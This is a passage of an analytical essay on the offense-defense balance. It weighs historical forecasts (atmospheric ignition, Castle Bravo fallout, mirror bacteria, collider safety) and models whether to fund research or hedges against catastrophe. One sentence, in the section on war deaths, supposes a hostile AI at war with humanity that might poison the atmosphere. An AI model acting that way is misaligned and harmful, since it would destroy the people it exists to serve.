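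This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that, like Baldwin's, improve the weapon but leave the defense as it is. But the mechanism works only if an adequate, affordable defense exists and the defender survives long enough to buy it. Researchers are trying to find out whether such a defense exists once the technology matures.

### What war deaths don't measure

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that war deaths don't measure the balance. The graph adds up deaths from every war instead of comparing particular attackers and defenders. Strong defenses can even increase deaths by prolonging wars, as in the First World War. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled much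 less than 1 percent. That looks more like conquest getting easier over the long run, although better transport and administration also help explain why states grew.

Counting cyberattacks has a similar problem, because businesses put valuable things online only if they expect to protect them. An internet with weak defenses would have been much smaller, and might have lost a similar share of its value to crime. Cryptography shows a clearer shift toward defense. In the Second World War, experts broke some of the most important military ciphers. As far as the public knows, no government today can break the best encryption directly.

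The graph's scale is also logarithmic, so each equal step up multiplies the death rate by ten. The rate varies from roughly 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. With eight billion people, that means between 80,000 and 8 million deaths a year. The reply accepts that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability, but points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter offers another explanation, that countries increasingly fight at the same time. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the world total.

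The most important objection is that a brief offensive advantage can be enough to wipe out a society, which then gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. The reply is mainly about a possible war between humanity and a hostile AI. Because an AI doesn't breathe, it might poison the atmosphere without needing to protect itself. Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend themselves would offer little reassurance in that case, or against human attackers who don't care whether they survive.

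A long average is also weak evidence about weapons that have existed for only part of it. No war destroyed civilization in the 600 years of the graph. If we treat those years as independent trials with a constant risk, the 95 percent upper bound on that risk is 0.5 percent a year, or 39 percent a century. For the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, the bound is 3.7 percent a year, and a risk that high would make catastrophe within a century almost certain. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't infer that from survival alone. The record is even weaker evidence because only people in a surviving civilization can look back at it.

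### Why the atmosphere didn't ignite

Predictions of physical danger deserve more trust when they rest on a mechanism that scientists can measure. The wartime fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere rested on such a mechanism. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe the calculation that Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up in 1946.

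Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which could heat the air around them and cause more fusion. The reaction would spread only if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Electrons in the hot air give off x-rays, which carry energy away. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin compared the two rates and found that the losses were greater at every temperature.

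Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a very high rate, based on the size of the nuclei. Even at that rate, energy losses always exceeded gains, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose. The report's abstract, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, gives the lowest ratio of losses to gains as about 1.6. That margin is small, but it applies at more than 100 billion degrees, and nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million.

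The report still recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In an article for the public the same year, Bethe (1946) also called the concern "very well taken". By then the United States had exploded three bombs, although Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton had concluded in 1942 that more experiments were needed to rule out a runaway reaction.

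The measurements, made in the 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that igniting the oceans would require seawater to have about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does. It would also require an explosion of 20 million megatons, which is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested.

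The measured fusion rates and this enormous margin are much better reasons to trust the calculation than the fact that the Earth survived. Someone who had put the chance of ignition at 10 percent would also have expected to survive the first test.

### Two failures at Castle Bravo

The lithium error in the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo shows that experts can get the physics of a similar device badly wrong. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein 2014) gives an expected yield of 6 megatons and an actual yield of 15. The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, and according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits and releases tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium. The designers had treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert, but fast neutrons from fusion split it too, releasing more tritium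 and more neutrons.

The designers of Castle Bravo understood the general theory but left out one reaction, which testing how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons could have revealed. They needed to predict the actual yield, and any reaction they missed would change it. The calculation about igniting the atmosphere was less exposed to this kind of error because it only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and it deliberately exaggerated the gains.

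The forecast of radioactive fallout failed for a different reason. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explains that the forecasters added three safety factors:

- They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6.
- They included particles as small as 70 micrometers across instead of stopping at 100, which doubled the danger area.
- They widened the danger area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

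None of this was enough, because they were wrong about where the fallout would come from. They expected it to fall from a column about 15 miles wide and assumed that most debris carried higher would stay in the stratosphere until it was harmless. But it fell from a cloud about 100 miles wide. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching islands 110 miles away, and it also contaminated inhabited atolls. Wellerstein blames a change in the wind, but the agency's history puts more weight on the size of the cloud.

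An earlier test had misled the forecasters. After the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the debris, and many thought the rest was trapped in the stratosphere. Wellerstein points out that they had mapped fallout mainly upwind of the explosion. They had therefore taken a lack of measurements as evidence of safety.

Months before Castle Bravo, researchers scaled up results from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, less than a ten-thousandth the size of Bravo, and wrongly concluded that the inhabited atolls would be safe. After Bravo, an Air Force officer claimed that scaling up a Nevada test would have shown the danger. Extrapolating from today's weapons to the mature offense-defense balance would be a much larger leap.

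### A warning about bacteria that don't exist

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* and in a long technical report that such bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous, although nobody had made one.

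The argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous starts from the fact that much of biology depends on molecules fitting together. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would struggle to infect or digest bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. *Microbial Primer* explains that human immune receptors would probably fail to recognize them too, so the body might not start its usual response. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and infect many species, including people.

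A mirror organism that nothing can eat or infect may be very hard to stop if it can grow and reproduce by itself. Scientists had known about this mismatch with other life for years. But according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, earlier enthusiasts missed the risk and thought mirror organisms would be safe because they would hardly interact with other life.

Later work has both supported and qualified the warning. Simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that some antibiotics would bind less well to mirror bacteria. But *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that some ordinary bacteria have capsules made of mirror-image amino acids, and that the immune system can make antibodies against these capsules. It concludes that people wouldn't be completely defenseless, though their immune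 response would probably lack the help it normally gets from T cells. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* adds that nobody yet knows how mirror bacteria would behave in a laboratory or a patient.

The 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so. The warning dampened enthusiasm for creating mirror cells, and some researchers have turned to defenses. For example, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror life.

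The warning can't yet count as a successful or failed prediction. If people follow the advice, nobody will see whether mirror bacteria would have spread. Researchers can test parts of the argument on harmless mirror molecules, but those tests can't show how a whole organism would fare in soil or a human body.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula for such doubts. A calculation gives the risk of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The total risk has a second part:

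total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe if it is. The total is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation based on the same argument would hardly help.

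A 0.1 percent chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven used about 30 steps to put one risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

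That safety case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the experiment still looked safe.

This example also shows that the formula's weakest point is that somebody has to guess the risk if the argument is flawed. Changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total in the earlier example to only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate. Their formula is most useful against extreme claims, because nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake. For instance, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports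 that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40.

The formula also applies to high probabilities. If an argument implies that offense is 99.9 percent certain to win, the possibility that the argument is flawed should lower that confidence.

The choice between security architectures doesn't require such tiny probabilities. In the earlier example, one person would accept up to a 12 percent risk of catastrophe under pluralistic security, and another only 4 percent. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but the risk would be 30 percent if the analysis were flawed. The first person could choose pluralistic security if the chance of a flaw was below about 40 percent, and the second if it was below 13 percent. A good argument about a single attack channel might meet either standard. A conclusion about every channel probably wouldn't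 meet the stricter one, because nobody can show that the list of channels is complete.

### Four tests for an estimate

The historical cases suggest four things to check before trusting an estimate.

The first test is whether a prediction relies on known mechanisms, measured under conditions close to the ones that matter. The calculation about the atmosphere eventually met this test, but French faith in morale never did. The Castle Bravo fallout forecast also failed it, because it relied on an unconfirmed theory about trapped debris.

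Safety margins should also be wide. Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the expected figure, and the forecast of deaths from bombing was at least ten times too high, so a margin of two offers little protection. The margins should cover the assumption most likely to be wrong, because even a wide margin fails if it covers the wrong one, as happened with the fallout forecasts.

Another test is whether different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. In a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them easier to rule out. The physicists also argued that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain stars that still exist. Such agreement is weaker evidence if one mistake could undermine all three arguments, just as agreement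 between AI models is weaker evidence if they were trained on the same text.

Finally, the method should have succeeded on comparable cases. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model of rare disasters correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. A model of defenses against pandemics, for example, should predict how often ordinary viruses get into protected buildings.

The table applies these tests to some of the claims about the mature balance.

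| Claim | Known mechanism | Wide margin | Independent support | Comparable successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good filters stop airborne pathogens, whatever their genes | Yes | Depends on the filter | Physics and measurements | Yes, in high-security laboratories |
| More searching for software flaws eventually favors defense | Partly | No, slow patching can reverse it | A similar pattern in a model of invasions | Not yet clear |
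| Defenders can deflect projectiles from another galaxy | Yes | Yes, if they see them in time | Little | None |
| Defense wins in every attack channel | No | Unknown | None | None |

The claim about software comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling theory, and measurements of patching speed could strengthen or weaken it within a few years. Only the last claim would settle the choice of architecture, and it does worst on every test.

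### Why the famous cases give no error rate

We can't estimate how often experts are wrong from nuclear physicists' two famous predictions, one right and one wrong, because people remember Castle Bravo for going wrong and the atmosphere prediction for its high stakes. They have mostly forgotten the same testing program's other predictions, including three that held up. Before the 1952 hydrogen bomb test, scientists judged that it was unlikely to cause a landslide and a tsunami, and that its dust was very unlikely to cool the Earth. In 1953, the scientific director of the tests rejected a naval officer's suggestion that large explosions might set off typhoons.

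Counting these would make the record look better, but the count would still be arbitrary, because nobody has a full list of such predictions. Governments may also have kept some failures secret, and a failure that destroyed civilization would have left no one to record it.

To estimate the error rate fairly, researchers would have to write down many predictions in advance and score every one. As with forecasting tournaments, that rate would apply only to questions that can be answered within a few years, and it would probably be too low for predictions about weapons nobody has thought of.

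## Dividing effort between research and hedges

An imperfect estimate of the mature balance is still worth having if it leads to a better choice. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when the decision can take a finding into account. The money and people used for research could instead go to a hedge, a measure that reduces the loss if the chosen security architecture proves wrong. The example below compares research with a hedge, using illustrative numbers.

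### What a study is worth

Suppose we score outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and offense has a 0.4 probability of dominating at maturity. Centralized security scores 0.6 in either world, because it stops attacks but may bring tyranny. Pluralistic security scores 0.9 if defense dominates and 0.2 if offense does. Without any research, pluralistic security has an average score of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

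which makes it slightly the better choice. Someone who knew the balance for certain would choose pluralistic security if defense dominated and centralized security if offense did, for an average of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78

Perfect knowledge therefore adds 0.16, and no study of the balance can add more than that.

A real study can be wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, whichever side dominates. It then correctly reports defense with probability 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7) and wrongly reports defense with probability 0.12 (0.4 × 0.3). The remaining 0.46 is the chance that it reports offense, in which case the civilization centralizes. The average is

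0.42 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.46 × 0.6 = 0.678

so the study adds 0.058, about a third of what perfect knowledge would. A study that is right 55 percent of the time adds only 0.007. Below about 53 percent the gain is zero, because a report of offense would be too weak to justify abandoning pluralistic security.

The answer also has to come before commitment, and if there is only an even chance of that, the 70 percent study adds 0.029. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* makes the general point that the value of information depends on how much the decision maker can still change. If dangerous capabilities had already spread too far for any authority to control, even a perfect study that found offense dominant would come too late to affect the choice.

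### What a hedge is worth

Now suppose that a hedge, such as a large stock of protective equipment, raises the score of pluralistic security in the offense-dominant world from 0.2 to 0.4. Without any research, the average becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The hedge adds 0.08, more than the 70 percent study does. Even a perfect study would add only 0.08 if its answer had a 50 percent chance of arriving late.

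With the hedge in place, the 70 percent study adds very little:

0.42 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.46 × 0.6 = 0.702

With the hedge, the gain from the study falls from 0.058 to 0.002. When the study's result is offense-dominant, centralized security scores 0.6 and hedged pluralistic security averages 0.596, so the choice between them hardly matters. If the hedge raised the offense-dominant score to 0.6, pluralistic security would be at least as good as centralized security in both worlds, and research on the balance would be worth nothing.

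Companies face a similar trade-off. *Operational Flexibility and Financial Hedging* finds that being able to postpone a decision is a substitute for financial hedging, so a company that has one gains less from the other. Other kinds of flexibility can make hedging more valuable, and so can research, under some assumptions.

### When research does better

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each figure is the improvement over having neither the study nor the hedge.

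| Change to the example | Study alone | Hedge alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Study is right 90% of the time | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.134 |
| Hedge raises the score by only 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| Pluralistic security scores 0 if offense dominates, or 0.2 with the hedge | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.078 |
| Offense dominance has probability 0.6 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Offense dominance has probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

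Research is better than the hedge when the study is accurate, the hedge is weak, or an unprotected pluralistic world would be disastrous. In the original example, research is better only if the study is right more than about 76 percent of the time.

Without research, the civilization would choose centralized security when offense dominance has probability 0.6. The hedge alone adds nothing, because it only makes pluralistic security as good as centralized security. But if the study reports defense dominance, the civilization can switch to pluralistic security, and the hedge gives it some protection if the report is wrong. Together, the study and the hedge add four times as much as the study alone.

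In the last row, the study is useless because neither result would change the choice. A report of offense would raise the probability of offense from 10 percent to only about 21 percent, and pluralistic security would still be better.

### Putting a price on research

These gains are not adjusted for cost, and studies are often much cheaper than hedges. If the hedge cost $1 billion and the 70 percent study cost $10 million, the study would add about 70 times as much per dollar as the hedge. Even with the hedge already in place, the study would add 0.002, which is still more per dollar than the hedge added. But that 0.002 disappears if the study is right 69 percent of the time instead of 70.

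Turning such gains into a budget normally requires putting a dollar value on a civilization. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids this by comparing how much global catastrophic risk (GCR) each dollar removes. Suppose the best available measure costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and research would reveal one that costs the same but cuts it by 1.5 points. The research is worth up to $500 million, because the research and the new measure would then cost $1.5 billion together and remove as much risk per dollar as the first measure.

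Barrett tried the method on a deliberately simple model that compared tracking and deflecting asteroids for 30 years, at a cost of $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone, at a cost of $1.8 trillion. When the model covered only asteroids and comets, tracking removed about 20 times as much risk per dollar as food storage. When it also included nuclear war, food storage was about 2.5 times as cost-effective as tracking, because the food could help people survive any of these disasters. Including nuclear war also raised the maximum value of perfect information from $400 million to $2 billion.

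Those amounts don't apply to the offense-defense balance, but the example is relevant because adding one more danger reversed the choice between the two measures. A study of one attack channel could likewise recommend a defense that looks like a poor purchase once the others are included.

### How research and hedges help each other

Research can identify which hedge works. Suppose there are two candidates, exactly one works, and the civilization can deploy only one. Choosing at random gives an even chance of gaining 0.08, for an average gain of 0.04. A test that picks the right one 90 percent of the time raises the average to 0.072. This increase of 0.032 is slightly more than the 70 percent study of the balance adds when it has an even chance of arriving in time. The test is also much easier than that study, because engineers can build both candidates and attack them.

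*The Four Pillars* lists several defenses against pathogens that need this kind of test. Triethylene glycol, a chemical used to process natural gas, seems to kill pathogens as a vapor and to be very safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough each year to treat all its industrial floor space continuously. Households might also be able to turn insulation into air filters and use furnace fans to keep contaminated air out. The essay calls this idea speculative and recommends stress-testing it. Under its proposed standard, randomly chosen people following a guidebook should be able to convert a building within two weeks to block between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of pathogens from outside.

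Building a defense also shows what it costs. The same essay says that 30 million reusable respirators, enough for America's critical workers, could cost less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Elsewhere it uses a price of $50, which would bring the total to $1.5 billion. It expresses hope that a dedicated effort would reduce the price and notes that some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends that the US government start by buying 200,000 for about $10 million, also about $50 each. Such a purchase would protect some people and could show how far larger orders reduce the price. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* argues that steady demand could also lead to better designs that last longer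 in storage.

A hedge can also give research more time. If rival powers agreed to delay commitment for ten years, and the delay made the 70 percent study certain to finish, the study's value would rise from 0.029 to 0.058. That benefit would be lost if nobody used the ten years for research. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the option value of avoiding an irreversible choice is never more than the value of information in the whole decision. In the example, that limit is 0.16. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree, as it would be for a government that could centralize partially.

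### Three hedges compared

Defenses that work against any pathogen are the cheapest large hedge with a published budget. *The Four Pillars* estimates that protective equipment, emergency protection for buildings and early detection could be widely available by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Detection would cost up to $100 million a year. The aim is to detect any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most people. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the pathogen has to be detected by the time about 0.1 percent of people have been infected.

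A good reusable respirator lets in less than 1 percent of particles. If it also filters exhaled air, and both an infected person and a healthy one wear one, less than 0.01 percent gets through. The infected person's respirator doesn't help much if the pathogen is also in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might be. Respirators also have to be made before the outbreak. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) expects protective equipment to fall far short of what vital workers would need. It suggests preparing to quickly expand ultraviolet disinfection, filtration and ventilation, and planning to house key workers at their workplaces.

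Formally verified software has been much more expensive for what it covers. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein reported a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, part of which went into tools that later projects could reuse. At an illustrative $200,000 per person-year, that is roughly $460 per line, or $460 million for a million lines. AI systems that write proofs should cut this cost a lot, but people still have to decide what to put in the specification.

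Verified software would be useful under either architecture. Independent powers could use it to protect themselves, and a central authority would need it because anyone who broke into its monitoring system could watch everybody or blind the authority. Its main side effect is that the AI used to produce it, which must understand programs well enough to prove them safe, can probably find flaws in unverified programs too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that developing AI for defense may also speed up offense, sometimes in unpredictable ways.

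Institutions for monitoring and agreement may cost the least money, but they carry the largest political risk. Nielsen observes that surveillance has been important wherever people have made the world safer, including in aviation and nuclear safety, but that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Technical methods could limit that power by letting a company screen an encrypted DNA order for dangerous sequences without learning what the customer is making, or letting an inspector confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Nielsen also credits the Pugwash conferences, where a small group of scientists discussed nuclear safety from the 1950s onward, with helping to make nuclear treaties possible. If he is right, the conferences were a very cheap hedge, but we can't test what would have happened without them.

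Limits on monitoring can also protect a civilization that centralizes by mistake. Suppose these limits raised the score of centralized security in a defense-dominant world from 0.6 to 0.7. Centralized security would then average 0.66, compared with 0.62 for pluralistic security without hedges. The civilization should therefore switch to centralized security, even though it has learned nothing new about the offense-defense balance.

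| Hedge | Cost | Main side effect | If defense dominates | If offense dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against any pathogen | Under $1 billion to start | May make a country less afraid to release a pathogen | Still reduces natural and accidental outbreaks | Limits deaths in one attack channel |
| Verified software | Perhaps hundreds of dollars per line at 2009 productivity | The AI tools may also help attackers | Lets independent powers protect themselves | Protects the authority's own systems |
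| Monitoring and agreement | Modest at first, much higher if worldwide | Gives power to those who monitor | Helps prevent unnecessary arms races | Limits who has dangerous capabilities |

The budget for pathogens is the easiest to justify because each part has a measurable goal. But it covers only one attack channel, while agreements could reduce attempts across all channels.

Private companies won't pay for all of this. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers quickly notice its absence. For instance, airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do worse when the harm is slow or falls on other people. A business may pay for verified software to protect its own customers, but it gains little by stockpiling masks for the public.

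### Defenses that alarm a rival

The example assumes that a hedge can only help. The Course Correct argues that this is often false between states, and cites missile defense, which can make war more likely by protecting one side.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each and one builds a shield that can stop 100. Against a full attack the shield is nearly useless, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the other side's missiles, only 50 are left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all. The rival can do the same calculation, so it may build more missiles or, in a crisis, launch before it loses them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, partly to avoid such an arms race.

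Stocks of respirators could have a milder version of this effect if they made a pathogen safer to release, as Countryland's walls did. One remedy is to help the rival protect its own people at the same time. That is practical for respirators, which cost tens of dollars each and reveal few secrets, but governments would be much less willing to share a missile shield. The Course Correct suggests an alliance with the rival could sometimes solve the problem.

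The essay goes further, claiming that people concerned about catastrophic risks put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions. It gives no spending figures to support this. The objection is also much weaker for lone attackers, because a treaty can't bind someone nobody has identified. It is a good reason to ask how rivals would react before building a defense, but not to give every institution priority over every filter.

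### How much research to fund

Governments are already paying for hedges. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports a British package of around £600 million in October 2026. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens and £130 million for cyber defense. The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million, some of which could pay for relevant tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered up to £200 million in model credits for the biosecurity work. None of the items CNA lists is specifically for research on the mature balance. Such research may be part of larger budgets for biosecurity or AI testing, so these amounts don't show how much anyone spends on it or how many people do it.

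One argument for a large research effort is that the stakes are high. If the difference between the best and worst outcomes were worth $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output, an improvement of 0.1% of that difference would be worth $100 billion. But Barrett found published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that ranged from $10 billion to infinity, so the estimated value of research depends heavily on which one people use. High stakes also justify spending more on hedges, so they don't determine how to divide the money between the two.

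The shortage of existing work is a better argument for research, because the first few researchers in a field can choose the most useful questions. In 2017 Barrett knew of only one study that had tried to compare protective measures numerically across a wide range of catastrophic risks, and it left out some of the risks.

AI labor could also make research very cheap. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had a model budget of $3,000. At that price, a thousand AI-written studies would cost $3 million. But if an expert paid $200,000 a year took a week to check each study, the checking would cost about $4 million and take one person roughly 20 years. A large effort would therefore have to spend much of its money on reviewers or choose questions whose answers software can check.

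Advocates of a small research effort can argue that past predictions give little reason to expect a study of every attack channel to be much more accurate than the 53 percent threshold. The answer may well arrive after the civilization has committed to an architecture, and information hazards reduce the study's value further. If the study has a 2 percent chance of helping someone mount an attack that lowers the score by 0.3, the expected harm is 0.006. That cancels nearly all the benefit of the 55 percent study, and it is three times the 0.002 that the 70 percent study adds if the civilization already has the hedge.

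Publishing selectively can reduce this harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares how much individual pieces of knowledge help attackers and defenders. Openness can make software safer because outsiders can point out flaws, but an army gains nothing by publishing a map of its minefields because outsiders have little to teach it about them.

Lohn offers a different reason to limit research on the overall balance. He doubts that it is useful to ask which side has the advantage in cyber conflict, because the goal is to shift the balance toward defense in either case. This argument is persuasive for decisions such as whether to fix software faster, but it doesn't settle the choice of architecture, because the right architecture may depend on which side has the advantage.

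The case for a large research effort is therefore stronger for particular defenses than for the mature balance as a whole. Tests of defenses can finish sooner, other people can repeat them, and they are useful even if nobody ever learns whether offense or defense wins.

### Buying one study at a time

A funder would do better to fund the cheapest study that could change its current choice, then reassess, than to set a research budget for the next thirty years. The funder writes down that choice, works out what finding would overturn it, and ignores any study that couldn't produce such a finding. It then compares the remaining studies by price, accuracy, chance of arriving in time and chance of causing harm. Barrett recommends starting with a broad, shallow comparison that gives only rough ranges, then adding detail where the value of information is greatest.

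In the original example, without the hedge, reassessing after the first study can save the effort of a second. If the 70 percent study reports defense, the probability of offense falls from 40 to 22 percent. Another study of the same quality would then be worthless. Even if it contradicted the first, the probability would only return to 40 percent, and pluralistic security would still be the better choice. If the first study reports offense, the probability rises to 61 percent and the civilization should lean toward centralizing. A second study is then worth about 0.009, because a contradictory result would reverse the decision.

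The rule would stop research too early if the funder applied it only to single studies. If the first study points to defense, one more study can't change the choice, but two more could if both pointed to offense. Together those two are worth about 0.023, provided their mistakes are independent. The funder should therefore consider short series of studies as well as single ones, and choose studies that use different methods.

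Work on hedges that look worthwhile under most assumptions shouldn't wait for research on the offense-defense balance. A government can order the first 200,000 respirators while researchers are still testing building filters, then use the respirator price and the filter test results to decide what to buy next. As hedges improve, fewer studies of the balance will be able to change the choice of architecture, and the money for the others can go to more hedges.
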